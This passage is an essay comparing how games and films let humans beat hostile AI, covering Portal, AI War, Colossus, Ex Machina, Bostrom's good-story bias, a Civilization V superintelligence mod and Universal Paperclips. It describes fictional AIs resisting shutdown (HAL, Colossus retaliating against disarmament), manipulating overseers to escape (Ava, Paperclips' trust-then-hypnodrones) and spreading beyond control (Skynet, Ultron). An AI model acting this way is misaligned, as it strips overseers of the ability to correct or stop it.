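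Valve arrived at this fight by watching people play. Steerpike recalls the developers saying that the big room with turrets on its many balconies was going to be the finale before they added an encounter with GLaDOS. That memory is second-hand, but it fits the account that Kim Swift, who led the design, and Erik Wolpaw, who wrote much of the dialogue, gave at the 2008 Game Developers Conference. They had tried a fast rocket battle, which shooter fans enjoyed and puzzle fans did not, and hardly anybody listened to GLaDOS during it. Testers remembered the fire pit as a high point, even though its solution is easy, so Valve made the final fight a similarly simple puzzle under time pressure, with pauses long enough for GLaDOS's jokes.

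Playtesting made GLaDOS easier to beat and easier to hear. The testers' reactions show what made a satisfying ending to a puzzle game, but nobody was testing what a laboratory's computer would do if it wanted to kill someone.

During the end credits, GLaDOS cheerfully sings that it is still alive. In Portal 2 (2011), Chell and a talking core called Wheatley wake it by accident. This time the player prepares for the fight. Wheatley knows the building and leads Chell behind the walls again, where she sabotages the turret factory and cuts off the neurotoxin, so both weapons fail when GLaDOS tries to use them. The laboratory also has an official procedure for replacing a corrupted central computer. GLaDOS refuses consent, and Chell has to press a button to resolve the stalemate.

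Wheatley, the trusted insider, becomes a worse tyrant as soon as he takes over. He moves GLaDOS into a small computer powered by a potato, and she becomes Chell's inside ally against him. The last fight ends when Chell opens a portal on the Moon and the vacuum drags Wheatley out of the building. GLaDOS then decides that killing Chell is too much trouble and lets her go. Chell is free, but GLaDOS, the AI antagonist of the first game, is running the laboratory again.

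### AI War counts how much the machine has noticed

AI War: Fleet Command (2009), a strategy game designed by Chris Park at Arcen Games, begins after humanity has lost a war against the machines. Two AIs hold a galaxy of typically 80 planets, and the player starts with one. The AIs have turned their attention to something outside the galaxy, and the opening story presents this inattention as humanity's only hope.

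Park turned the idea into a number called AI Progress, which the player can always see. As it rises, the AIs send larger waves of attacking ships and eventually more advanced types. It goes up when the player does things the AIs would notice. In the standard rules, destroying the command station that holds a planet adds 20 points, and destroying a warp gate, through which attack waves can arrive, adds 5. Destroying one of the AIs' data centres subtracts 20. Depending on the settings, the number also rises a little over time. Patches changed some details over the years, but the principle stayed the same.

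Suppose a player captures ten planets and destroys the warp gates on four of them. That adds 10 × 20 + 4 × 5 = 220 points, and raids on two data centres bring the total down to 180. A player who tried to conquer the whole map, as people do in most strategy games, would add more than 1,500 points from command stations alone, and the AIs' fleets would probably defeat them long before they finished.

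So capturing a planet has to be worth the points it adds. One with a research station that unlocks new ships may be worth a 20-point increase, but an empty one on the way to somewhere else isn't. Experienced players destroy the guns on an empty planet and leave its command station standing, so that their fleet can pass safely without raising the number. To win, the player has to destroy the home command stations of both AIs, so a successful campaign is a long, quiet preparation followed by two sudden attacks.

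AI War states openly, as System Shock does not, that a machine this powerful would win if it gave the player its full attention. For the player to win, its AIs must be inattentive and also measure danger badly. They respond to the number of stations they have lost, but barely to a fleet gathering next to their home planet. Destroying a data centre calms them when it should alarm them. Each AI also has a home that it can't abandon, so it is still physically tied to one place.

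The real program has an easier job than the fictional AIs, for the reason Soren Johnson gave about games in which the two sides play by different rules. The rules supply it with ships according to AI Progress, so it doesn't have to mine metal or plan an economy. It decides how the ships fight. Park could therefore make the enemy far stronger than the player without writing software that was good at building an empire.

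### Pragmata sends another AI

IDUS, the AI of the Moon base in Pragmata, rarely gloats. PC Gamer's *AI is the villain in Pragmata* compares it to a white blood cell reacting to a foreign body, in this case Hugh Williams, an engineer in a high-tech suit. IDUS has no hatred or vanity, so it lacks one of a villain's standard weaknesses. Capcom compensates by giving Hugh a companion, Diana, an android who looks like a little girl.

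In a typical fight, armour protects the robot, so Hugh's shots do little until Diana hacks it. When the player aims at the robot, a small grid appears beside it. The player steers a cursor across the squares to a goal with one hand while moving Hugh out of danger with the other. When the cursor reaches the goal, the armour opens and exposes the weak points for a short time, and Hugh shoots them until they close. Diana creates the weak points each time, so they aren't a flaw that IDUS overlooked.

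The director, Cho Yonghee, told PC Gamer that the concept dates from around 2020, before AI was as advanced as it is now, and that he wanted the AI enemy and a helpful AI in the same story. Diana shows Hugh things that a human wouldn't see, and becomes more like a person as she learns to cooperate with him. For Cho, this shows that AI can be used for good or bad purposes.

It also means Hugh doesn't have to understand or outwit IDUS himself, because a machine of comparable abilities, Diana, does that for him. The difficulty is instead that Diana must be clever enough to break into the base's robots and reliable enough never to turn on Hugh. Players have to accept her loyalty much as System Shock 2 players had to accept the scientist's, though in Pragmata it isn't a trap.

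The comparison with a white blood cell also highlights that IDUS doesn't learn. An immune system remembers an infection and responds faster the second time. If IDUS did the same, Diana's method would work on a few robots and then stop. Instead, the game keeps it working, with harder grids, because the player has spent hours getting good at it. The late plot turn that shifts much of the blame to another android makes IDUS less of a villain but doesn't explain why its robots never learn.

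### What a retry is worth

It is hard to measure how much retries help in these four games because the designers tuned everything else as well. ChoomBattler, a fan-made website for playing the Cyberpunk trading card game, provides a cleaner case because in November 2026 it had a boss that nobody had designed to be beatable.

PlayGround.ru, a Russian games site, reports that an account quickly rose to the top of the ranking with 92 wins and 5 losses, having played nearly all of its games within a day without stopping to sleep. The developers contacted the owner and learned that the player was a bot, an enthusiast's personal experiment. Instead of banning it, they took it off the leaderboard, named it The Rogue AI after a staple of the Cyberpunk setting, and let anybody challenge it in unranked matches. Winners get a profile badge.

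*This Cyberpunk TCG AI has a 97% win rate* (Self, 2026) quotes the developer's answer to suspicions that the bot cheats. The bot connects like any other player, and the server never sends it the opponent's hand, deck or face-down cards. It learned by playing millions of games against itself, not from games on the site, and it uses ideas from AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. It is the reverse of SHODAN, since its story is a joke and it plays very well.

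The bot still loses about one game in 34, presumably because card games involve luck. A player with a perfect draw can beat a much better opponent, and the bot has to guess the cards it can't see.

If a player's chance of winning a single game is *p*, and the games are independent, the chance of at least one win in *n* games is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. PlayGround.ru, the only source for these totals, counts over 15,500 wins for the bot and 468 losses, which makes *p* about 468 / 15,968, or 2.9 per cent. Self's count on 10 November was smaller, with 6,999 bot wins in 7,202 games, but gives almost the same rate.

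| Record | Player's chance per game | Games for an even chance of one win | Games for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder run, 92–5 | 5.2% | 14 | 44 |
| 10 November, 6,999–203 | 2.8% | 25 | 81 |
| Larger total, about 15,500–468 | 2.9% | 24 | 78 |

The ladder run contains only five losses, so its higher rate may be chance. The other two rows both imply that a player who loses 97 games in 100 needs about 24 attempts for an even chance of the badge, and about 78 to be fairly sure of it. At 15 minutes per game, 78 games take less than 20 hours, about as long as many people spend on a single big adventure game. In that time, a player will probably beat an overwhelmingly better opponent at least once.

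The assumption of independence is wrong in at least two ways, which have opposite effects. First, players differ in skill, and the 2.9 per cent is an average over games played by both experts and beginners. Suppose half the challengers win 0.5 per cent of their games and half win 5.4 per cent, which gives nearly the same average. After 24 games, 11 per cent of the weaker group and 74 per cent of the stronger group will have won at least once. That is about 42 per cent of all challengers, not 50, and most of the weaker group will still not have won after 78 games.

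Second, players learn. The bot doesn't train on its games on the site, so a trick that works once should work again, and a careful player's chances should improve with every loss. Ordinary bosses are much easier to learn. The demon in Dark Souls never varies its attacks, so a player with a 3 per cent chance on the first try may have an even chance by the thirtieth. Designers can therefore make a boss look invincible at first and still expect most players to beat it in an evening.

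A boss is also much easier to beat if the player can save during the fight, even if the boss is equally strong. Suppose a fight has four stages, like the revised one against SHODAN, and the player has a 40 per cent chance of surviving each. With a save after every stage, the player needs 2.5 attempts at each stage on average, or 10 in all. Without saves, the player must survive all four in a row, which has a 2.6 per cent chance (0.4⁴), and will on average start the fight about 39 times and play about 63 stages.

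Retries help only if the player has some chance of winning and can try again after a defeat. A challenger who had to beat The Rogue AI on the first attempt would fail 97 times in 100. One who had to beat it twice in a row, with no retries, would succeed about once in 1,160 times. Self played it repeatedly and did not earn the badge.

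## Do films give the same victory?

Film heroes hardly ever get a retry. When Dave Bowman, the astronaut in 2001: A Space Odyssey (1968), tries to stop HAL 9000, the computer that runs his spaceship, he has one attempt, and if he fails he dies. A director who wants the hero to win has to make that attempt succeed. But a director can also let the hero lose, because viewers, unlike players, don't have to beat the machine themselves. Some of the best-known films about hostile AI end that way, though in most of them the machine loses.

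The films described here are a selection. They show which endings writers have tried, and they prove nothing about how common each ending is.

### Films in which the machine loses

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL kills the rest of Bowman's crew and refuses to let him back into the ship. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock, enters HAL's memory room and pulls out the modules one at a time while HAL begs him to stop. Bleasdale, in *Will HAL kill Hollywood*, calls this a murder. HAL controls the air and the doors, but its memory is in a room that a person can walk into, so it is about as exposed as GLaDOS.

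In Terminator 2 (1991), the heroes never meet Skynet, the military AI that will start a nuclear war, because it doesn't exist yet. They do fight a robot that Skynet sent back from the future, and they destroy it in a vat of molten steel. That fight resembles a boss fight, but the heroes defeat Skynet itself by destroying the research that would lead to it, before anyone can build it.

Terminator 3 (2003) reverses that victory. The heroes travel to a bunker to destroy Skynet's central computer but find only an old fallout shelter, because Skynet is software running on ordinary computers all over the world. They can't shut it down, and the missiles launch. Most games with an AI antagonist depend on there being a central computer to destroy.

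In I, Robot (2004), VIKI, the central computer at a robot company's headquarters, decides that robots must take control of people to protect them. A detective destroys VIKI by injecting its brain with nanites, microscopic machines that eat it away. The company, which built VIKI, keeps the nanites in the same building, so the hero has a weapon close at hand, as the player does with the incinerator in GLaDOS's chamber.

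Ultron, in Avengers: Age of Ultron (2015), is harder to kill because it can escape through the internet into another robot body. The heroes' friendlier AI, Vision, locks Ultron out of the internet, leaving it only its bodies, which the heroes smash. Pragmata also relies on a second machine to do what no human could.

The Entity, in *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), has no body and has spread through the world's networks. The heroes fetch its original source code from a sunken submarine and combine it with a hostile program written by one of their team. This drives the Entity into a single storage device, which a pickpocket pulls out at the right instant. Much of the plot is therefore about getting the villain into one place. Stat Significant's newsletter essay *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* calls the Entity uninteresting and jokes that its only weakness is Tom Cruise.

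In RTÉ's *Why do so many films show AI going rogue*, Paula Murphy, who wrote the book *AI in the Movies*, says these plots are attractive because people can capture or destroy a single rogue AI much more easily than they can untangle themselves from the AI they use every day. She was discussing *Atlas* (2024), in which Jennifer Lopez hunts down a renegade robot. The technology site Verdict reads the endings of *Atlas* and *T.I.M.* as a message that people can overcome malicious AI. In *T.I.M.*, the owner of a murderous household robot stops it by saying a safe phrase. In *M3GAN 2.0* (2025), the victory again depends on another machine, as the killer doll from the first film sacrifices itself to stop a military android.

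### Films in which it makes peace, or wins

In WarGames (1983), a military computer tries to launch a real nuclear war because it can't tell one from a simulation. A teenager gets it to play tic-tac-toe against itself, and every game is a draw. The computer then runs through its plans for nuclear war, finds that nobody wins any of those either, and stops without being defeated. The trick works because the computer's goal is to win and it can learn that winning is impossible, so the same lesson wouldn't stop a machine with a different goal.

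The Matrix Revolutions (2003) ends in a truce. Agent Smith threatens the machines as well as the humans, so Neo offers to stop him if the machines call off their attack on Zion. They agree, and they withdraw after Neo does his part. Neo can bargain only because the machines have a problem they can't solve without him. In Mercy (2026), a detective has 90 minutes to convince an AI judge that he didn't murder his wife, and he survives by finding the evidence.

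Colossus: The Forbin Project (1970) is the bleakest of the well-known cases. The United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that no enemy can switch it off. Colossus joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and demands obedience. When the scientists cut the connection between the two machines, it launches missiles until they restore it. When they secretly try to disarm its warheads, it notices and detonates missiles in their silos. The film ends with Colossus ruling the world and its makers still shut out by the defenses they built for it.

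*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), which includes films among its hypothetical cases, points out that VIKI in *I, Robot* has the same goal as Colossus: both would imprison humanity to end conflict. Colossus wins and VIKI loses, but their motives and intelligence don't explain why. The outcomes differ because the screenwriters put VIKI's brain within reach of a man with a syringe and Colossus's inside a mountain.

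Ava, the robot in Ex Machina (2014), wins with hardly any weapons. Its maker, Nathan, keeps it locked up and invites a young programmer, Caleb, to test it. Ava persuades Caleb that it loves him, so the one person who could have stopped it reprograms the locks to help it escape. Ava kills Nathan with the help of another robot, leaves Caleb trapped in the house and leaves by helicopter.

Many viewers are on its side too, since Nathan is cruel to his robots. Companion (2025) goes further. Iris, a robot girlfriend, kills the man who owned and manipulated it, then drives off in what is plainly meant as a happy ending. When the audience wants the machine to get away, its victory doesn't feel like a defeat for humanity.

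### How often the machine loses

A search found no scholarly count of how AI films end, and academic studies tend to sort the films by other features. For her doctoral research, summarized in *Künstliche Intelligenz im Film*, Nadine Hammele sorted about 70 Western feature films from 1970 to 2020 by story structure. According to *Threat, liberation and relationship* (Kurpicz-Briki, 2024), 29 of them are about a threat, 21 about an AI's liberation from humans who want to imprison or destroy it, and 20 about a relationship. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the threats came mainly from toughness and physical strength, and in the 2010s more from cunning, manipulation and networks.

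*Robots in movies* (2024) examined the main tropes and human-robot relationships in 34 films and franchises. Stat Significant used a trained model to sort 24,000 film summaries from Wikipedia and found that AI characters are villains about half the time, a share that has hardly changed in seventy years. That share doesn't show how many of the villains lose.

The closest thing to an answer comes from the science fiction writer Jason Boyd. Boyd, in *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, classified 157 films by outcome:

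| Outcome | Films | Share of all | Share of films with a serious threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat averted | 81 | 52% | 80% |
| No doom | 56 | 36% | – |
| Full doom | 20 | 13% | 20% |

People in these films stop a serious AI threat four times in five. The figures are rough because one man did the classifying, his text gives the dataset as 61 films in one place and 157 in another, and he defines a category for threats still active at the end but leaves it out of his table.

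Boyd's doom category also includes films whose heroes win the last fight. He counts Oblivion and 9 as full doom because machines devastated the Earth before the story begins. Yet the heroes of both films destroy the main machine at the end, much as the player of Horizon Zero Dawn defeats HADES centuries after other machines have wiped out humanity. Boyd also counts The Matrix (1999) as full doom, in which humans have lost the war but Neo beats Agent Smith. His count of the 81 films therefore probably understates how often a hero defeats the enemy.

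Boyd explains the pattern much as game designers explain beatable bosses. Films need a crisis and a resolution, and total doom makes sequels difficult and leaves audiences unhappy. He calls the result "warnings built around wish fulfillment".

### Nick Bostrom's good-story bias

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that this might lead people to misjudge real dangers. He raised the possibility in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

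People's sense of which futures are realistic may come from television, films and novels, since much of what they encounter about the future is fiction. Writers choose stories that are enjoyable to follow, so few films show humanity suddenly going extinct with no warning and no successors. Heroes fighting off robot warriors are more fun to watch, so that future becomes familiar and starts to feel likely, while sudden extinction feels far-fetched. Bostrom calls this good-story bias. People who suspect they have it should raise their estimate of the likelihood of boring futures and lower that of exciting ones.

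One of the paper's examples shows a boring future. Someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. A film of this would have no villain's speech or final battle and would last about five minutes.

The bias exaggerates the robot war as well as the victory, so fiction doesn't simply make people complacent. Suppose somebody gives a 10 per cent chance to a war with machines that humans win and 2 per cent to sudden extinction, then corrects for the bias by halving the first figure and doubling the second. Their total for both disasters falls from 12 per cent to 9, but their figure for extinction rises to 4. The share of these disasters that they expect humans to survive falls from five in six to five in nine. Bostrom accordingly says only that the correction would possibly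 raise the total probability of existential risks.

He offers no evidence for the first step, that fiction shapes people's estimates. He calls research on risk perception messy and its results ambiguous. Most drivers, for example, think they are safer than the typical driver, but one study he cites is consistent with the public judging risks rationally. He also warns that firm findings about personal risks might not carry over to extinction. Good-story bias is therefore a plausible hypothesis with a clear mechanism, but showing that it affects people would require experiments on audiences.

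### Fictional evidence

Five years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, quoted Bostrom and went further in his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He had already used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461. He begins the 2007 essay by complaining that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, the first response was a mention of the Terminator films, The Matrix or Asimov's robots.

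A careful person could try to correct for Bostrom's bias by adjusting the odds. Yudkowsky thinks this isn't enough, because a forecaster can admit ignorance and spread probability over many outcomes, but a novelist has to decide what happens. To show how unreadable a story written in probabilities would be, he parodies one in which a space hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent.

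A story also picks out one possibility before anyone has a reason to consider it. Yudkowsky explains this with bits of evidence. One bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities, so singling out one among 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits. He says that anyone who starts by asking whether AIs will put people in capsules, as in The Matrix, has jumped to a scenario about that specific without the first 98 bits. Most of the work of forecasting is finding the scenarios that deserve attention, and starting from a film skips that work.

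He worries most about the questions that the choice of scenario raises. The Matrix brings to mind robot armies beating humans after a long struggle, so people ask who would win instead of how many kinds of mind an AI could have, or how much depends on how its makers set it up. On this view, people who ask whether humans could beat a real SHODAN are already mistaken, even if they conclude that humans would lose, because they assume there would be a fight.

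Yudkowsky argues that people treat a film like a historical case from some other planet, which might or might not repeat itself here. They don't have to believe what they see. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the Terminator films. He caught himself making the same mistake when somebody used a character from a Vernor Vinge novel to argue that brain implants wouldn't make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his equipment, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

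### Replies to both arguments

Humans lose in many famous AI films. Colossus wins, Ava escapes and Skynet launches its missiles. These endings weaken the idea that films teach certain victory, although by Boyd's count such films are a minority. They are less effective as a reply to good-story bias, since even the bleak films are dramatic. Colossus announces itself, makes demands and argues with its creator for most of the film. Viewers will also watch extinction if there is time for a plot first. In Don't Look Up (2021), a comet destroys humanity, but the characters get about six months' notice, and the film is about how they waste it. The bleak films don't answer Yudkowsky's objection at all, because Colossus is fictional evidence just as much as Terminator 2 is, so it doesn't prove that AI is dangerous.

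A better reply is that fiction keeps the danger in view. A 2024 data essay in The Pudding on how science fiction has changed describes the typical recent story as one in which the characters face an existential threat and the author is warning about the present or the future. Bostrom grants in a footnote that fiction can give people some sense of disasters that have never happened, and he names *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* as exceptions to a general bias towards happy endings. Yudkowsky's complaint also supports this reply, because people who immediately mention *The Terminator* already know the idea of a machine that turns on its makers. Their picture of it may be wrong, but they are probably easier to talk to about the risk than people who have never thought about it.

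Some critics also objected to dismissing fiction as such. In January 2008, the Amor Mundi blog post *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* criticized futurists, including Yudkowsky, who treat science fiction as an irrational way to think about the future, and noted how much bioethics also relies on fictional stories. The comparison is partly fair, since Bostrom's superintelligence that consumes the solar system is also an invented scene. But a philosopher can change any detail of the scene and check whether the conclusion still holds, and doesn't need to entertain anyone.

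Isabella Hermann, a political scientist, opposes treating films as forecasts at all. In *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021), she argues that science fiction tells dramas for a human audience, and often makes its AI human-like or autonomous so that the drama works. On that reading, Colossus may be a film about governments and the Cold War, and asking whether its ending is realistic misses the point. Her argument is consistent with Yudkowsky's view that such films are poor evidence about machines, but it leaves open whether audiences use them as evidence anyway.

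### What a viewer accepts and a player doesn't

The scientists in Colossus try everything that seems reasonable, and each attempt fails. A viewer needs to see each failure only once to understand that these people have lost. If a player had the same job in a game and their plan to disarm the warheads failed, they would assume that they had done it wrong, reload and try again more carefully. After ten attempts they would look up the answer online and be furious to learn that there wasn't one. Unlike a film, a game has to give the player something to do that makes a difference, and a reason to keep going after a failure.

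A game can still end without an explosion. The last scene of WarGames would work very well in a game, because the hero's trick with tic-tac-toe is a puzzle that a player could solve at a keyboard. Path of Neo replaced Neo's surrender in The Matrix Revolutions with a fight, partly because the surrender would not work well in a game.

Film audiences can also change sides. Ex Machina mostly follows Caleb, and by the end a viewer can feel sorry for him and still be glad that Ava is free. A player who had spent ten hours as Caleb would still be controlling him, stuck behind a locked door. The same story would become an ordinary winnable game if the player controlled Ava instead and won by getting out of the house.

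A film can give its hero the player's biggest advantage, the chance to try again after losing, but it can show only a few of the attempts. In Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die (2026), a man from the future walks into a Los Angeles diner to recruit strangers against a rogue AI, and he has already tried this more than a hundred times with different groups. Bostrom's paper rules out this kind of trial and error for existential risks, since an extinct species can't learn from its mistakes. The film's audience hears about most of the failed attempts in a line or two of dialogue, while a player would have had to play them.

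## Which games refuse to let the player defeat the AI?

Harlan Ellison wanted his game to frustrate people. Its villain, an AI called AM, had killed nearly everyone on Earth, and he saw no reason why players should be able to beat it. A few other makers have withheld the usual victory over an AI, for different reasons. Arcade games without a win state could offer a high score instead, but a game with a story has to give the player something else to achieve. Despite their reputations, most of the story games below still let a determined player destroy the machine.

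### How to be kind to AM's prisoners

*I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* began as a 1967 short story by Harlan Ellison. In the story, AM, an AI, has tormented its five prisoners for 109 years. At the end, they attack one another, and AM turns Ted, the only survivor, into a blob that can't harm itself. Game developers loved Ellison's work but thought it couldn't be made into a game, according to Cork (2025) in *What Is I Have No Mouth, And I Must Scream?*, a feature that *Game Informer* first ran in 2012. The publisher, Cyberdreams, gave the job to David Sears, a magazine writer who had never worked on a game. Sears asked Ellison why AM had chosen to save these five people, which nobody had asked him before, and the game grew out of the answer. Each of the five got a past, a source of guilt or fear, and their own chapter.

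In *Interview with Harlan Ellison*, Toperzer (2013) asked why the game had no precise win condition. Ellison said he had announced from the start that he would make "a game you cannot win". When the company objected that this wasn't fair, he replied that he didn't care about the people who would buy it, and that they should be out planting trees.

He also had a serious reason. In the short story, the only people who escape AM are those whom Ted and his fellow prisoner Ellen kill to end their suffering. Ellison considered those killings a last act of kindness and wanted the game to reach the same moment, which would be unnecessary if the player could simply beat AM.

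His other reason is weaker. He told Toperzer that AM is a god, and that he modeled its character on an indifferent universe where lottery wins and cancer come at random. But AM hates five particular people and has carefully designed a personal torment for each, which an indifferent machine would have no reason to do.

Sears had to explain to Ellison why players wouldn't be satisfied if every path led to a crushing defeat. "We can't have only negative, punishing endings," he recalled saying. They compromised on an optimistic ending that gives humanity another chance, though people will very likely waste it again.

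The player chooses one of the prisoners, and AM sends that person into a scene built from their worst memories. The player mostly walks around, picks up objects and talks. To get through, the player has to make the character behave better than they did in the past, and the background of the character's portrait brightens as they do. Gorrister, for example, finds his wife hanging from a meat hook in a freezer, and he has to forgive her for what went wrong in their marriage by lifting her down.

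Ellison was sure that nobody would think of this, but David Mullich, the producer, told him it would be the first thing players tried, because they click on everything. That is a problem for a game about ethics. A player can forgive Gorrister's wife without thinking about forgiveness at all, much as they would pick up a key.

After the five chapters, the player sends a character into AM's own mind, which the designers divided into areas named after Freud's id, ego and superego. The Russian and Chinese war computers, which AM absorbed long ago, offer to help, and the player learns that several hundred people are asleep in a colony on the Moon. The story can then end in several ways:

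- If the attempt fails, AM turns the character into the helpless blob of the short story, with a version of its famous last line.
- If the player disables AM but trusts the other two computers, they take its place and the sleepers die.
- In the best ending, the character shuts down all three computers and stays inside the machine as its guardian. The sleepers wake up, and Earth slowly becomes habitable again.

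One of the best-known "unwinnable" games can be won, and winning defeats the enemy. Eighteen years after its release, Ellison was still telling Toperzer that players couldn't win, which was true of his intention but not of the finished game. Toperzer came closer by saying that players can get a decent outcome, but the characters they have been looking after still don't escape.

The German version may have come nearer to Ellison's wish by accident. Nimdok, one of the five, is a former Nazi doctor, and the publisher cut his chapter from that version. Players have reported that this made the best ending impossible to reach. Ellison remembered trouble in Germany over the character, but Mullich recalled waiting for a controversy that never came.

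Critics raved about the game's bleakness and its willingness to take on taboo subjects, Cork reports. Ellison claimed that AM topped magazine lists of the greatest game villains for the next ten years because it was merciless and relentless. It is unclear from the lists whether players admired AM because it seemed unbeatable or because Ellison, who also voiced it, was very good at portraying hatred.

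### A counter that everybody shares

In January 2018, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge released a mod for the strategy game Civilization V. Shai Shapira developed it, and the researcher Shahar Avin managed the project. The mod has no AI antagonist in the usual sense. Rock, Paper, Shotgun's *The creator of the Civilization V superintelligence mod on AI safety* (2018) describes the superintelligence as a technology that can end the game for every player.

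A player can win the ordinary game through science by launching a spaceship to Alpha Centauri. The mod replaces the spaceship with a superintelligence. Players collect AI research points from special buildings, and the first civilization to finish the research wins. But every research centre on the map, whoever owns it, also adds to a single AI risk counter. If the counter reaches 800, a rogue superintelligence destroys humanity and everybody loses. The rogue AI has no army or capital city to attack, so the only defence is to keep the counter from reaching 800.

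Safety centres, which become available later in the game than research centres, slow the counter. Players can build them at home or pay city-states, the small neutral cities on the map, to build them. According to the abstract of a talk by Avin in the Civic Tech Field Guide, players can also negotiate AI treaties with other civilizations.

Suppose four civilizations have five research centres each, and each centre adds one point per turn to the counter. The counter reaches 800 in 40 turns. If one cautious player never builds a research centre, it still gets there in about 53 turns, so giving up the race delays it by about 13 turns. Restraint works only if the other three players join in, or if someone funds enough safety research to cover everyone's risk.

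Avin told The Verge, in *An institute studying ‘existential risk’ has made a Civilization mod about superintelligent AI*, that investing in safety is in some sense altruistic and that the mod tries to replicate this. He was surprised by how hard the risk was to manage when he was stuck between two aggressive neighbours and the wars used up his resources. Avin and his colleagues wrote the mod's rules, so this difficulty isn't a finding about the world, but it arose from those rules without anyone scripting it.

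### What was wrong with the mod

The reviewer in Rock, Paper, Shotgun's *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod* liked the idea but didn't have much fun. Nearly everything the mod adds comes late in the game, when a player who is ahead is already hard to stop. PC Gamer's *University of Cambridge launches Civ 5 superintelligence mod* passes on the makers' advice to start in the modern era for that reason. The Rock, Paper, Shotgun reviewer was so far ahead of the other civilizations that he didn't need to build research centres recklessly or use militarised AI, which strengthens an army but adds a lot of risk. He waited until he could build safety centres.

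The dilemma disappeared because the computer opponents were too weak. The reviewer admits that this was partly due to the difficulty level he chose, and thinks the temptation would be interesting in a game he could only just win. The mod needs serious rivals to create an AI race, so it depends on Civilization's ordinary opponents far more than a boss fight would.

He also questioned the lesson. He thought the mod was right that the means to build advanced AI arrive before the means to make it safe, and that the first to succeed may take everything. But he objected that players can see exactly how close they are to disaster, while much of the real danger comes from nobody knowing how close it is. He conceded that a long game that could end at any moment without warning wouldn't be enjoyable either.

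Mike Cook, the researcher behind the game-designing program Angelina, criticized the mod more harshly on his blog Games by Angelina. The MetaFilter thread *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018) quotes his post at length. Cook's main objection is that the takeover always happens unless players avert it, when it should only be a possibility. He thought this taught players that AI is fundamentally unsafe and that any experiment with it will destroy civilization. This might not matter from a hobbyist, but Cambridge's name gave the message academic weight. He also compared the safety labs in the game to CSER itself, and called the mod "less like a public awareness effort and more like a branding activity".

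Part of this criticism is unfair. Players who fund enough safety research can do unlimited AI research and win by building a superintelligence, so the mod hardly teaches that every experiment ends in ruin. His point about certainty is much stronger. Researchers disagree about how likely a takeover is, but in this mod a reckless civilization never avoids one.

The reviewer and Cook both complained about the same rule, the fixed limit of 800. A random rule would answer both complaints but create another problem. Suppose that, once research had become dangerous, each turn carried a 1 per cent chance of disaster. After 50 turns, about 40 per cent of games would have ended in disaster. In the other 60 per cent, reckless players would have won, and some of them would conclude that safety research is a waste of money.

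CSER wrote explanations of the arguments but put them in the Civilopedia, the game's built-in encyclopedia. The Rock, Paper, Shotgun reviewer found the entries only after he finished playing.

### Intelligence Rising

A group of academics including Avin also developed Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI in which people handle the uncertainty themselves. The first complete version came from a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019. Its makers moved it online in 2020 and returned it to tabletop play in 2022. Participants play political leaders and their AI advisers, or the chief executives of technology companies and their teams. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, they try to act as those people might over the coming decades. They decide what to research, what to keep secret and whom to make agreements with.

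People run the sessions with cards and dice, so the organisers can include things that Shapira couldn't easily put into a Civilization mod. A facilitator can respond to a plan that nobody foresaw, as a dungeon master does, which is what the System Shock team had wanted for SHODAN. Because the dice add luck, a team's result may not reflect how careful it was. In the discussion afterwards, somebody can explain when a careless team succeeded only by luck.

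Sessions build towards the point where some team can make an AI powerful enough to transform society, and the safety work done by then affects whether that goes well. There is again no villain to shoot, as the players compete against one another, and they can all lose.

After running 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, its three lead facilitators concluded that good futures almost always required coordination between players with strong reasons to compete, whether companies or countries. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the project supports growing alarm that runaway competition will lead to reckless adoption of unsafe technology.

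Those games are weak evidence about how a real race would go, because the facilitators wrote the rules that make racing dangerous. They are better evidence about how people behave in such a race, although the participants knew that it was an exercise and that nobody would go bankrupt or lose an election. Intelligence Rising does show that adults will spend hours on a game about dangerous AI in which they have no enemy to fight but can succeed by reaching an agreement and keeping it.

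### The humans in Universal Paperclips

In Universal Paperclips (2017), a browser game by the American designer Frank Lantz, nobody defeats the AI because the player is the AI. The game is based on a thought experiment associated with Nick Bostrom, in which a machine told to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

At first the player clicks a button to make one clip at a time, sells the clips and buys machines that make more. Human supervisors grant the AI "trust", which limits how much computing power it can add. The player earns trust by producing more clips, and later by curing cancer, bringing about world peace and giving the supervisors large gifts of money. Then a project called Release the HypnoDrones appears. The player spends the trust on it with a single click, and humans no longer appear in the game. The next screen shows how much of the Earth's matter is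 left to convert.

The humans in Lantz's Universal Paperclips cannot resist the AI because the game gives them no health bar, army or turn. Their only power is to withhold trust, and by the time that matters they have already given the AI too much. The player later fights a war in space, but the enemies are the AI's own probes that no longer aim to make paperclips.

Players mostly loved *Universal Paperclips*. About 450,000 people played it in the first eleven days, according to *Wired*, and many of them spent an evening causing human extinction without quite noticing when it happened. The game ends when the universe has run out of matter, so the player does win.

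### The machine that keeps people alive in SOMA

SOMA (2015), a horror game by the Swedish studio Frictional Games, is set in a research station at the bottom of the Atlantic after a comet has killed everything on the surface. The player controls Simon, a man who had his brain scanned in Toronto in 2015 and wakes up in the station about ninety years later.

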